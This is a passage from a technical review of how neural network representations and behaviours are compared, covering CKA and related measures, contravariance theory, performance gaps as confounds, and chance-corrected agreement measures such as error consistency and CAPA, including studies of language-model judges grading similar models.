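In another test, most pairs of models scored no better than chance on a version of CKA that depends on exact distances between very close items. The models had similar sets of neighbours for each item, but the distances to those neighbours differed. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which items are neighbours. This is a weaker version of the Platonic hypothesis, because full convergence of the geometry would also imply it. It is also close to what Huh and colleagues found, since their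 main trend was in neighbour overlap.

### Does competence or size cause the remaining trend?

Calibration removes the similarity that size produces by chance, but it does not show that competence caused the rest. If wider networks really learn more similar neighbourhoods, whether or not they predict text better, the calibrated scores would still rise with performance. The 204 pairs also contain only 12 language models, so the trend is based on far fewer than 204 independent cases.

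Bangachev and colleagues argue that width can make representations more alike by making their shared structure clearer. In their account, a network represents each item as a combination of a few attributes, each with its own direction in activation space. For the Golden Gate Bridge, the attributes might include being a tourist attraction and carrying traffic. A wider layer has room to keep these directions further apart, so the attributes interfere less with one another. The researchers tested this on 30 models by extracting attribute directions with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The directions overlapped less in wider models, but the raw activations for different items did not.

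They also doubt that calculations with random matrices, like the one above, apply to real networks, whose activations are far from random. This objection has less force against calibration, which shuffles real activations. Gröger and colleagues found that the chance threshold also rose with width in two families of vision transformers when the number of images was fixed at 1,024, with a correlation of 0.88. Greater width can both raise the chance threshold and improve the match above it.

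A second experiment by Bangachev and colleagues comes closer to isolating how well models have learned something. They compared language models with text-embedding models on common English words, using nearest-neighbour overlap, and found that the models agreed more on frequent words than on rare ones. They used the same models for every word, so width and depth cannot explain the difference. The researchers take it as evidence that more training data leaves less noise in a representation, which would also help explain why stronger models agree more. But frequent words differ from rare ones in other ways, such as tending to be shorter and to have more meanings.

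Later work has questioned whether similarity still rises with capability in newer language models. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that it does, provided the captions are clean and informative. It also found that vision and language models remain much less similar to each other than to models of their own kind. Two highly capable models can therefore differ greatly even if similarity rises with capability.

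### The trend depends on the images

The choice of test items affects the result, and caption quality is one example. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* provides another. Across its 64 vision models, accuracy gaps were closely related to CKA on most single-domain datasets but only weakly on ImageNet.

Not all of the 23 datasets fit this contrast. One single-domain dataset, a collection of house numbers, did not show the strong link. The link was consistently weak on specialised images such as medical scans. It varied widely among datasets with many kinds of object, and some of these behaved like single-domain datasets. The researchers suggest that these offer networks less background to use, because one crops each picture tightly around its object and others have very low resolution.

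In this study, the researchers mapped the models by CKA on three datasets and found no clear grouping by size or architecture. Models trained to match images with text formed their own groups, as did most of those trained without labels. Chance probably contributed little to the similarity on ImageNet, because 10,000 images are enough to keep the chance floor below 0.1 for layers of up to about 1,000 neurons. But models with different training objectives also tended to differ in training data. For instance, only the image-text models had been trained on the very largest datasets.

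Two competent models may be alike because they share a training objective. The researchers conclude that the Platonic hypothesis holds for some datasets but not others.

### Do harder tasks leave fewer solutions?

There is also a theoretical reason to expect successful models to be alike. Cao and Yamins (2024) propose the *contravariance principle*, which states that for networks of a given size, harder tasks have fewer solutions. If a task has only a few solutions, two networks that both succeed at it are likely to have found similar ones.

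*Contravariance Theory* turns this idea into theorems. The first concerns two networks whose activations match at two successive layers, up to a linear map and a shift. Between the layers, each network applies a nonlinear function to every neuron separately. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and so puts a kink in the neuron's response where its input crosses zero. A linear map cannot create or remove a kink, so the two networks can match both before and after the nonlinearity only if their kinks coincide. This requires their individual neurons to correspond, apart from rescaling.

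The theorem covers only the neurons that a network uses for the task. The theory defines a task's difficulty at a layer as *m*, the fewest used neurons with which a network of that design can reach a given loss. If the layer has *d* neurons, at least a fraction *m*/*d* of them must have a counterpart in the other network. For example, if a task needs at least 80 of a layer's 100 neurons, at least 80% of the layer's neurons must have a counterpart.

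Under a second theorem, which assumes less, if the two networks match at the final layer, their earlier layers also match, provided each layer is *minimal*, meaning roughly that it has no redundant neurons. The proof works backwards one layer at a time and excludes some exceptional settings of the weights. These settings would have zero probability if weights were chosen at random, but training does not choose weights at random, and whether it favours the exceptional settings is an open question.

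Two real networks never match exactly, so the theory includes an approximate version, in which the fraction of neurons guaranteed to correspond falls with the square of the mismatch at the final layer. That mismatch will usually be large when one model solves the task and the other mostly fails. The guaranteed fraction can then fall below zero, where the theorem implies nothing. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect two successful models to be alike, but it doesn't predict how similar a successful model and a failing one will be.

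The evidence on task difficulty is mixed. *Contravariance Theory* cites work by Huang and colleagues on recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step. When trained on harder tasks, these networks developed more similar dynamics across training runs but less similar weights. By contrast, the networks that Morcos and colleagues trained to memorise the same shuffled labels had very different later layers, even though their outputs on the training images were nearly identical. This does not refute the theorem, because those networks may have had many redundant neurons, and nearly identical output probabilities can come from quite different values in the layer below.

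The accurate but dissimilar models on ImageNet may not contradict the theory either. A task with 1,000 classes is not necessarily hard in the theory's sense if there are several ways to solve it. The models had also trained on different tasks, whereas the theorems concern two solutions to the same task.

Even a perfect match between neurons does not guarantee a high CKA. Suppose two networks both represent the same ten uncorrelated patterns with equal strength, one neuron for each. Now give the second network 100 copies of one of its neurons, and divide the outgoing weights of the copies by 100. Its outputs stay the same, and every pattern still has a counterpart in the other network. The duplicated pattern now has strength 100 in the second network's Gram matrix, however, so CKA falls from 1 to

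$$\frac{100+9}{\sqrt{10}\,\sqrt{100^2+9}}\approx 0.34$$

*Contravariance Theory* proposes ways to remove this kind of redundancy before computing CKA or RSA. A linear CKA very close to 1 implies that one representation fits the other closely after rotation and rescaling, so for two competent models, a very high CKA is more informative than a low one.

The theory also predicts that, among models that perform well, regression from one model's activations to the other's will track behaviour better than CKA or RSA, because regression can discount duplicated neurons. Bo and colleagues found the opposite in 2024, but their collection included many poorly performing networks, some with random filters, and the theory does not apply to those. The prediction has not yet been tested on a collection of only models that perform well.

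## Is the performance gap a confound or part of the finding?

If one network has learned a task and another has not, their representations probably differ, and a measure that detects this is working correctly. Some researchers even judge measures by how closely they track differences in performance. Others have shown that networks can give the same answers from very different activations, which makes performance a questionable standard for judging measures. Whether a team should remove a performance gap from its comparison depends on what caused the gap and what the team wants to claim.

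### Judging measures by performance

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, wanted a way to choose between similarity measures that contradict one another. They propose that a good measure should be sensitive to changes that affect what a network can do, and not to changes that don't. Their main test of what a representation can do is *probing accuracy*, which they measure by freezing the network, training a linear classifier on one layer's activations, and recording how often the classifier is right.

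To score a measure, they collect many representations that vary in, say, seed and layer, and take the most accurate one as the reference. For each of the others, they compute the difference between its accuracy and the reference's, and its distance from the reference under the measure. The measure's score is the rank correlation between these differences and distances. The table gives some of their results for BERT, an early transformer language model. Projection-weighted CCA is the variant that Morcos and colleagues used.

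| What varied | What performance meant | Procrustes | Linear CKA | Projection-weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | Probing accuracy | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Seed and number of deleted components | Probing accuracy | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Seed of the final training stage | Accuracy on sentences built to defeat shortcuts | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Seeds of both training stages | Accuracy on a stress test with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
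| Seeds of both training stages | Accuracy on a stress test with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

CKA weights patterns by their squared variance, and it did worst when the researchers deleted low-variance components. In BERT's last layer, they had to delete 97% of the components before the CKA distance between the damaged representation and the original exceeded the distance between models trained from two different seeds. By then, probing accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63%, where chance is 50%. Procrustes distance exceeded the equivalent threshold when accuracy was still 70%.

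The measures' most surprising success was on the shortcut test. The models performed about equally well on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy on the trick sentences ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. Ding and colleagues computed all three measures from ordinary sentences only, yet each measure partly tracked these differences in accuracy. No measure did well on the two stress tests.

The choice of reference model matters for weak models. A low-accuracy model may be far from the accurate models and even further from other low-accuracy models, which make different mistakes. The performance gap therefore predicts the score better when every pair includes a strong model.

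*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025) is a larger benchmark with 24 measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs. Two of its six tests concern performance. For each architecture and dataset, the researchers trained ten models that differed only in seed and compared all 45 pairs. One test correlates the dissimilarity of each pair's representations with their difference in accuracy. The other correlates it with the difference in their outputs, since two models with equal accuracy may get different items wrong.

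Most measures correlated only weakly with differences in accuracy. In the three example settings reported in detail, linear CKA's correlation was 0.27 for a graph network, −0.06 for BERT and 0.36 for an image classifier. The highest correlations among the 24 measures were 0.42, 0.35 and 0.36, each from a different measure. CKA correlated more strongly with differences in output for the graph network (0.58) and BERT (0.48), but slightly less strongly for the image classifier (0.30).

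Runs of one architecture trained with one recipe probably differ little in accuracy, which would make any correlation hard to detect. ReSi restricted these tests to such runs to keep out confounders, so we can learn little from the results about a 55-point gap between two architectures. Another ReSi test is closer to that case because it checks whether a measure can separate models trained on true labels from models trained on partly or wholly random ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, CKA scored 1.00 for the image classifier but only 0.66 for the graph network and 0.59 for BERT.

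Newer measures have improved some of these scores. In *From Layers to Networks*, Khandait and Gerken (2026) compare several layers at once. They turn each layer's Gram matrix into a table of probabilities for a random walk that tends to step between similar inputs, multiply the tables for several layers, and compute CKA from the combined tables. In a combined table, two inputs are strongly linked only if a path through similar inputs connects them across the layers. The correlation with accuracy differences rose from −0.06 to 0.43 for BERT and from 0.48 to 0.58 for SmolLM2, a newer language model. On the antonym stress test, the new measure scored 0.41, compared with 0.24 for the best older one.

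The progress is uneven. For SmolLM2, an older variant of Procrustes had already reached 0.57, and no measure exceeded 0.38 on the image classifiers. Using layers from across the whole network worked best in the accuracy test, but using only the deepest layers worked best in the output test. Some of the gain may therefore come from fitting the choice of layers to the benchmark.

### What a measure that follows behaviour detects

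In *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024) compared 19 vision models with very large gaps in competence, including convolutional networks, transformers and some untrained networks with random weights. On each of 20 datasets, they trained a linear classifier on every model's activations and compared the classifiers' outputs in several ways, such as whether they misclassified the same images. Across pairs of models, this behavioural similarity correlated at 0.70 with Procrustes, 0.66 with linear CKA, 0.53 with RSA, 0.30 with linear regression from one model's activations to the other's, and 0.22 with CCA.

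The untrained networks may explain much of this ranking. The researchers also calculated how well each measure separates groups of models, using *d′*, the distance between two sets of scores in units of their spread. Procrustes separated trained from untrained models with an average *d′* of 3.73, against 0.57 for CCA and 0.55 for regression. Every comparison of behaviour also separated trained from untrained models, with a *d′* of at least 1.68, but none of them separated convolutional networks from transformers well (the highest *d′* was 0.61). So in this collection, a measure could follow behaviour closely by detecting training, even if it barely detected architecture.

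A researcher who cares about architecture might prefer the opposite standard. *Measuring the Measures* (2025) ranks measures by how well they tell model families apart, and puts RSA first. Bo and colleagues found that soft matching, which pairs up individual neurons, separated families best, with a *d′* of 1.61.

Tests like those of Ding and colleagues favor measures that track competence, but the more closely a measure does so, the more a performance gap will tend to change its scores when researchers use it to compare architectures.

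### The same answers from different representations

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out exactly how much freedom a task leaves to the representation in a two-layer linear network. The network multiplies an input *x* by one weight matrix to get its hidden activations *h*, and multiplies those by another to get its output:

$$h=W_1x,\qquad \hat{y}=W_2h=W_2W_1x$$

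Replacing *W*₁ with *QW*₁ and *W*₂ with *W*₂*Q*⁻¹, for any invertible matrix *Q*, leaves every output the same because the two changes cancel. But the hidden activations *h* become *Qh*, and their Gram matrix generally changes unless *Q* is a rotation or reflection.

The hidden layer can also carry information that the output weights ignore. Suppose two networks represent a task pattern at strength 1, and one also carries an irrelevant pattern at strength 10, which its output weights multiply by zero. The networks give identical answers to every input, but their CKA is 1/√(1 + 10²), or about 0.10. That is lower than the 0.29 between a competent model and a failing one in the earlier toy case.

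Braun and colleagues prove that if a network only has to produce the right outputs, its hidden activations can take almost any arrangement. In one example, the activations for a set of items form the outline of an elephant. But if the network must also keep its hidden activations and output weights as small as possible, the training data determine the Gram matrix of the hidden activations. Minimising the size of both weight matrices also gives a unique Gram matrix, but usually a different one. Two networks that satisfy these different constraints can therefore compute the same function and still score below 1 on a similarity measure that compares Gram matrices.

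Noise in the weights might push real networks towards the constrained solutions. Resisting that noise requires them, whereas doing well on new data or resisting noise in the inputs does not. Random changes to the weights cause more error when the hidden activations and output weights are large, so networks are least sensitive when both are small.

The proofs cover only linear networks, but the researchers found similar freedom in a nonlinear network that classifies handwritten digits. They changed its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants, while its predicted class for every training image stayed the same. This shows that such representations are possible, but not that training usually produces them. Before the change, the network's representation reflected the digit classes, and ordinary training may favour representations of that kind.

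CCA ignores invertible linear maps, so the *Q* transformation would not change its score. But it can still give low scores to models that behave alike. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a class of models that includes common language models and image classifiers. These models turn an input into a vector, take its inner product with a vector for each label, and convert the results into probabilities. Under a mild condition, if two such models give exactly the same probabilities for every input, their representations match up to an invertible linear map. If the probabilities are only nearly equal, the representations may not be close to matching in this way.

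To see why, we can picture each label as a direction in space, with the inputs for that label clustered around it. We can then build a second model by shuffling the directions among the labels and moving each cluster along with its label. Both models still give the right label the highest probability for every input. They differ only in which wrong labels are more likely, because the clusters have new neighbours. If we lengthen the label vectors, the probabilities of all the wrong labels shrink towards zero in both models, and so does the difference between the models' outputs, but the clusters stay where they are.

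In a simulation, Nielsen and colleagues lengthened the label vectors from 3 to 18. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the mean CCA correlation between the representations never rose above 0.001.

They also found shuffled clusters in trained networks. Two runs of the same CIFAR-10 classifier had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18 but a mean CCA correlation of only 0.55. The truck images lay between automobiles and ships in one run and between automobiles and horses in the other. This is weaker evidence than the theorem might suggest, because the divergence between the two runs was about 1.1, so their outputs were far from identical. The representation also had only two dimensions, which limits how ten clusters can neighbour each other. The example shows that equally good models can differ in representation,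 but not that models with nearly equal outputs do so in practice.

### Similar representations, different answers

The separation can also run the other way. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, studied ImageNet classifiers trained to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to their inputs. The more robust the models were, the more similar their representations became, but the less often they agreed about ordinary images. Where two of the most robust models disagreed, CKA and Procrustes even gave higher similarity than where they agreed. (The trend in representations did not hold consistently on two smaller datasets.)

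The researchers traced the disagreement to the final classification layer. They replaced this layer in each robust model with a newly trained one and left the other layers unchanged. The new classifiers were less accurate than the originals but agreed with one another more. A difference in behaviour, and perhaps part of a performance gap, can therefore come from the last layer even when the representations below it are alike.

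Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, offer an account that accommodates both kinds of separation. They call two representations functionally similar for a task if each contains all the information about the correct answer that the other contains. With *Z*₁ and *Z*₂ for the representations, *Y* for the answer and *I* for mutual information, the condition is

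$$I(Z_2;Y\mid Z_1)=I(Z_1;Y\mid Z_2)=0$$

One definition counts two representations as functionally similar if, once we know one, the other tells us nothing more about the answer. This definition concerns what a good classifier could extract from the representations, whereas functional similarity elsewhere in this literature usually concerns the outputs that models actually give. The robust classifiers could therefore meet this definition and still give different outputs.

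Representational similarity is the same condition with the whole input *X* in place of *Y*. It amounts to functional similarity on the hardest possible task, reconstructing the input. Two representations that meet this condition are functionally similar for every task whose answer depends only on the input. Functional similarity on one task does not imply representational similarity, because two networks can keep the same information about the answer but discard different details of the rest of the input.

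In practice, a network can use only the information that its later layers can extract. Almudévar and Ortega therefore restrict the definitions to a chosen family of predictors, such as linear ones, and show that stitching estimates the restricted quantity. They tested the account on 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 vision models. As representational similarity approached 1, so did the proportion of pairs with high functional similarity. But many pairs with low representational similarity were also functionally similar.

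The direction of stitching matters when models differ in performance, so Almudévar and Ortega stitch in both directions and take the lower ratio of stitched to original accuracy as the score. For example, model A might have 95% accuracy and model B 40%. If B's upper layers still reach 40% with A's representation, but A's upper layers fall to 40% with B's, the ratios are 1 and 0.42. The information missing from B's representation therefore lowers the pair's score to 0.42.

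The two sides disagree less than they first appear to. A measure should ideally detect task information that model A has and model B lacks, but it should not rate all equally accurate models as alike. Bo and colleagues agree. They want to avoid high similarity scores for models that behave differently, but they do not expect every pair that behaves similarly to score high.

### Is competence a mediator or a sign of confounding?

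Even an ideal measure would leave open why B lacks the information. A causal diagram, which joins variables with arrows from cause to effect, helps to separate the possibilities. Suppose the team gave both architectures the same data, the same computing budget and equally careful tuning, and B still reached only 40%. Architecture then affects the representation along two paths:

$$\text{architecture}\to\text{competence}\to\text{representation}$$

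$$\text{architecture}\to\text{representation}$$

Competence is a *mediator* here, a variable through which architecture affects the representations. If the team removes the performance gap, they measure only the part of architecture's effect that does not pass through competence.

Now suppose that the team designed A, spent weeks tuning it, and trained B once with A's settings. The relevant path is

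$$\text{training effort}\to\text{competence}\to\text{representation}$$

Effort differs between A and B only because of how the team ran the experiment, so the unequal effort is a confound, and it shows up as the performance gap.

The best remedy for this confound is to tune B properly and retrain it. Equalising accuracy afterwards is worse because it would remove any part of the gap that B's architecture caused, and it could leave effects of unequal training that do not show up in accuracy. For example, two models trained on different data may be equally accurate and still represent their inputs differently because of the data.

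A network computes its activations before it gives an answer, so its accuracy does not cause them. The mediator is how much of the task the network has learned, which accuracy measures imperfectly. Accuracy can mislead when, as in the robust classifiers, the final layers change the answers without changing the underlying representation.

Performance gaps often have both causes. Even "the same training" is ambiguous, because a learning rate that works well for architecture A may work badly for B. Giving each architecture the same number of tuning attempts is usually fairer, but the result still depends on how many attempts each one gets.

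### Two quantities

The team could be trying to measure either of two things. The *difference as trained* is the total difference between the architectures under a stated training procedure, including whatever follows from one of them learning the task better. The *difference at equal competence* is what remains when both have reached the same level *c*. If *s* is the similarity score and *R* the representation from a randomly chosen run, we can write them as

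$$D_{\text{trained}}=1-\mathbb{E}\,[\,s(R_A,R_B)\,]$$

$$D_{\text{equal}}(c)=1-\mathbb{E}\,[\,s(R_A^{\,c},R_B^{\,c})\,]$$

The overall difference between two models' representations and the difference that remains at equal competence both include some variation between runs of the same architecture. A seed baseline, which compares runs that differ only in their random seed, can help to estimate that variation. Researchers usually estimate the difference at equal competence by comparing the models at matched performance.

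Two of the earlier toy cases show that the level *c* matters. In both, only A has learned a solution. B would learn the same solution in one case and an unrelated one in the other. The table gives the CKA scores.

| Case | As trained | Both solve the task | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same solution | 0.29 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Unrelated solutions | 0.45 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

As trained, the pair with unrelated solutions looks more alike than the other pair. When both models in each pair succeed, the other pair looks more alike. If two failing models were compared, the architectures with unrelated solutions would look identical, because neither model has yet learned the part on which they differ.

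Which quantity the team needs depends on what it wants to say about A and B.

| Claim | Quantity needed |
|---|---|
| Networks trained by this procedure have different representations | Difference as trained |
| Choosing B instead of A changes the representation | Difference as trained, with equal data, tuning and compute |
| A and B solve the task in different ways | Difference at equal competence, at a level where both solve it |
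| Architecture affects the representation apart from how well the network learns | Difference at equal competence, at each level the claim covers |

The score of 0.2 is relevant to the first claim whatever caused the performance gap. An engineer who wants to know whether an analysis of A's activations will carry over to B as it stands, for example, has no reason to correct for B's poor performance. The team would still need several runs of each architecture and would need to check what score would be expected by chance. For the second claim, the team must also show that it gave B a fair chance to perform well.

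The score cannot support the third claim, because B at 40% does not solve the task. If the team retunes B until it reaches 95% and CKA between the two models rises to 0.8, most of the original dissimilarity came from B's poor training. If CKA stays at 0.2 after retuning, the team has better evidence that the architectures arrive at different solutions, provided that runs of the same architecture are much more similar to each other.

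B may also never reach 95%, however well the team trains it. In that case there is no difference at 95% to measure for these architectures, because B has no solution to compare with A's. The team could still stop A's training at 40% and compare the two there, but the result would describe how A represents the task before learning it.

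## How do measures of behavioural agreement correct for unequal accuracy?

A performance gap also distorts comparisons of models' answers. For answers, however, researchers can calculate exactly how much agreement two models' accuracies would produce by chance, and subtract it. This correction works well for models of similar accuracy, but it does not put models A and B, which are 95% and 40% accurate, on the same scale as a well-matched pair.

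### Why raw agreement misleads

Suppose we mark each answer only as right or wrong, and two models are each right on a random 90% of the items. Both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of items and both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they agree on 82% even though their errors are independent. Two independent models at 50% accuracy agree on only 50%, so raw agreement makes any two accurate models look similar.

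Raw disagreement is just as hard to interpret. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reports that pairs of language models chose different answers on 16% to 76% of questions in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Unequal accuracy can account for part of that range, since a model with 90% accuracy and one with 30% must differ on at least 60% of questions. Models of similar accuracy also disagreed often, but they could still agree more than independent models would. With ten options per question, two independent models with 70% accuracy would differ on half the questions, so a pair that differed on only 40% would agree more than expected by chance.

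### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed *error consistency* to remove this chance agreement. Both models answer the same items, and the observed overlap, *c*<sub>obs</sub>, is the share of items on which both are right or both are wrong. Two independent models with accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂ would have an expected overlap of

$$c_{\text{exp}}=p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

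Error consistency is the excess over this figure, divided by the largest excess that would be possible if the overlap could reach 1:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between human raters, corrects for accuracy when it is applied to whether each answer is right. For example, if two models at 80% accuracy are both right on 70 of 100 items and both wrong on 10, their observed overlap is 0.80. The overlap expected from independent models with the same accuracies is 0.68, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. A kappa of 0 means the errors overlap as much as those of independent models, and a negative value means they overlap less.

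Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, point out that the numerator is a covariance. If *r* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then for two models

$$\kappa=\frac{2\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_1,r_2)}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

So kappa measures whether the two models find the same items hard.

Geirhos and colleagues used kappa to compare ten people with 16 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. In one experiment, each image combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, and the shape was the correct answer. Pairs of people had an average kappa of 0.331, but ResNet-50, a widely used network, averaged only 0.068 with people. The networks agreed with one another more than people did. The highest kappa, 0.793, was between two networks from different families, one with 121 layers and one with 18. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and networks very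 likely use different strategies. They regard consistent errors as necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy, because two different sorting algorithms, for example, always produce the same sorted list.

Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) later showed how imprecise these values can be. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, they reanalysed a larger 2021 experiment with 52 networks by repeatedly resampling its trials. People still agreed with one another more than networks agreed with people, but each network's confidence interval overlapped its neighbours', so the ranking of similar networks was uncertain. In simulations, the interval for a single kappa was still about 0.2 wide with 400 items. The researchers recommend at least 1,000 items and an accuracy of around 75%.

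Newer models agree more closely with people on at least one task. Athreya and Malladi tested 45 models on black silhouettes of objects, using answers from the same ten people. The models were more accurate than the people in 34 cases, but only four reached the average kappa between people, 0.489. The highest kappas were between 0.54 and 0.59. The 80 test images are too few to show that any model agrees with people better than people agree with one another.

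### The limit when one model is much worse

If model A is 95% accurate and model B is 40% accurate, their expected overlap is 0.95 × 0.40 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.41. On 100 items, A makes only five errors, and kappa depends entirely on how many of those five items B also gets wrong.

| A's errors that B shares | Both right | Both wrong | Observed overlap | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 35 | 0 | 0.35 | −0.10 |
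| 3 of 5 | 38 | 3 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 5 of 5 | 40 | 5 | 0.45 | +0.07 |

Geirhos and colleagues give the general limits:

$$|p_1+p_2-1|\;\le\;c_{\text{obs}}\;\le\;1-|p_1-p_2|$$

Two models that both have 95% accuracy can reach a kappa of 1, so a kappa of 0.07 between them would suggest nearly independent errors. For A and B, 0.07 is the maximum, which occurs when B fails every item that A fails. Subtracting chance agreement therefore does not make kappa comparable between pairs with equal accuracy and pairs with unequal accuracy. In the extreme case where one model is always right, Klein and colleagues prove that kappa is 0 whatever the other model does. The observed and expected overlap both equal the other model's accuracy.

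The same limit affects the experiment with mixed shapes and textures. People identified the shape on 62% to 86% of trials, but ResNet-50 on only 18%. Given these accuracies, the maximum possible kappa between ResNet-50 and a person averages about 0.12. The observed kappa was 0.068, more than half of that maximum. Pairs of people had closer accuracies, so their maximum kappa was much higher. The accuracy gap therefore partly explains why kappa was 0.068 between ResNet-50 and people but 0.331 between people. However, the gap is itself evidence of different strategies, because ResNet-50 mostly classified images by texture.

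### Can rescaling fix it?

Dividing kappa by its attainable maximum would let models with unequal accuracy score 1, but a score of 1 would no longer mean that they behave alike. A and B would score 1 if B failed all five items that A failed, even though they would still differ on 55 of 100 items. For these two models, the division would also multiply any sampling error by about 15. Even if B's errors were unrelated to A's, B would fail all five items about 7% of the time, giving a perfect score by chance.

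Klein and colleagues interpret kappa by supposing that one model copies the other's result, right or wrong, on some share of the items and answers the rest independently. If the models are equally accurate, kappa equals the share copied. Otherwise, it equals that share multiplied by a mismatch factor, which depends on which model does the copying. In our example, a kappa of 0.068 could mean that B copied 42% of A's results or that A copied 8% of B's. Klein and colleagues recommend choosing items that the reference observer gets right half the time, because the mismatch factor is then 1. Unequal accuracy still limits kappa, however. If the reference observer is 50% accurate, a model that is 95% accurate cannot have a kappa above 0.10.

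Another approach estimates a correlation that does not depend directly on accuracy. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, assume that each yes-or-no vote depends on whether a hidden, normally distributed score falls above or below the model's threshold. They then infer the correlation between two models' hidden scores, known as the tetrachoric correlation. If we apply the same idea to right and wrong answers, a hidden correlation of 0.5 gives a kappa of 0.33 for two models at 50% accuracy but only about 0.06 for A and B. If the normality assumption holds, the hidden correlation puts both pairs on the same scale.

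Estimating the correlation still requires enough errors. With a hidden correlation of 0.5, B would fail an average of 4.6 of the five items that A fails, compared with 3 if the models were independent, and 100 items are too few to tell these cases apart reliably. Li and Hai could not estimate the correlation for models that voted nearly the same way on every item. Where they could estimate it, open-weight models from different families had average correlations of about 0.6.

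### CAPA

Error consistency counts two wrong answers as agreement even if the models chose different wrong options. It also ignores how confident each model was. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA) to address both problems for multiple-choice questions. Its observed agreement is the probability that the models would choose the same option if each drew its answer from its own probabilities:

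$$c^{p}_{\text{obs}}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\;\sum_{o\in O(x)}p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

Here *D* is the set of questions and *O*(*x*) the options for question *x*. For the expected agreement, let *p̄* be the average probability that a model gives to the right option. An independent model gives *p̄* to the right option on every question and spreads the rest evenly over the wrong ones, so

$$c^{p}_{\text{exp}}=\bar p_1\bar p_2+(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)\,\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\frac{1}{|O(x)|-1}$$

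CAPA then combines the two quantities exactly as kappa does:

$$\kappa_p=\frac{c^{p}_{\text{obs}}-c^{p}_{\text{exp}}}{1-c^{p}_{\text{exp}}}$$

Unequal accuracy also limits the range of CAPA. If A and B answer four-option questions with complete confidence, their expected agreement is 0.38 + 0.05 × 0.60/3 = 0.39. Their observed agreement must still lie between 0.35 and 0.45, so CAPA can range only from −0.07 to +0.10.

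Using probabilities also makes the score depend on confidence. In an example by Goel and colleagues, two models choose the same option on both of two yes-or-no questions but with different confidence. Error consistency is 1 and CAPA is 0.21. The less confident model gives its chosen options probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6. Comparing this model with a copy of itself gives a CAPA of only 0.09. A low CAPA can therefore mean that the models have low confidence rather than that they differ.

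### Judges that favour similar models

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether language models that grade other models' answers favour models similar to themselves. They gave 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions to 39 models, once as multiple choice and once without options, and computed accuracy and CAPA scores from the multiple-choice answers. Nine judge models then marked the free-form answers right or wrong without seeing the correct ones. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked as correct 71% of the answers from a much smaller model in its own family, which had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, which had scored 51%.

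Across the evaluated models, the share of answers a judge accepted had an average correlation of 0.84 with CAPA. The researchers did not take this as proof of favouritism, because they expected less accurate models to have lower CAPA with a strong judge even after the chance correction. They therefore calculated partial correlations, which measure how closely acceptance and CAPA are related after removing the part of each that accuracy predicts. These ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across the nine judges and were all statistically significant, so accuracy explained only part of the original correlation.

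In a second experiment, stronger models trained on answers from weaker ones improved more on tasks where CAPA between the two was lower. As in the first experiment, the correlation shrank after controlling for the accuracy gap, from −0.85 to −0.35. Both experiments needed a separate control for accuracy even though CAPA already corrects for chance agreement.

The judges' favouritism may come simply from shared mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used judges' own answers as the answer key and found that each judge overrated models less accurate than itself. When a judge and a model give the same wrong answer, the judge marks it right. Goel and colleagues caution that their results are correlational. To show that similarity causes the higher grades, they would need to make a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable.

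### Do better models make the same mistakes?

Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 language models into five groups by accuracy and averaged each model's CAPA with models in its group from other developers. The average rose with accuracy on both MMLU-Pro and a set of reasoning tasks. Models in a group have similar accuracies, so this design largely avoids comparing models of unequal accuracy. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so the researchers doubt that question difficulty explains the trend.

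Confidence could explain some of this trend, if more accurate models are also more confident. But the trend also appeared with other similarity measures, and Kim and colleagues found a similar one without using probabilities, by measuring how often two models choose the same option when both are wrong. On a benchmark where random wrong answers would match a third of the time, pairs of the 71 models matched 60% of the time on average. Kim and colleagues then used a regression to predict this rate from both models' accuracies and whether they came from the same company. For models from different companies, it predicts 74% agreement if both are one standard deviation above average in accuracy, 58% if one is above and the other below, and 52% if both are below.

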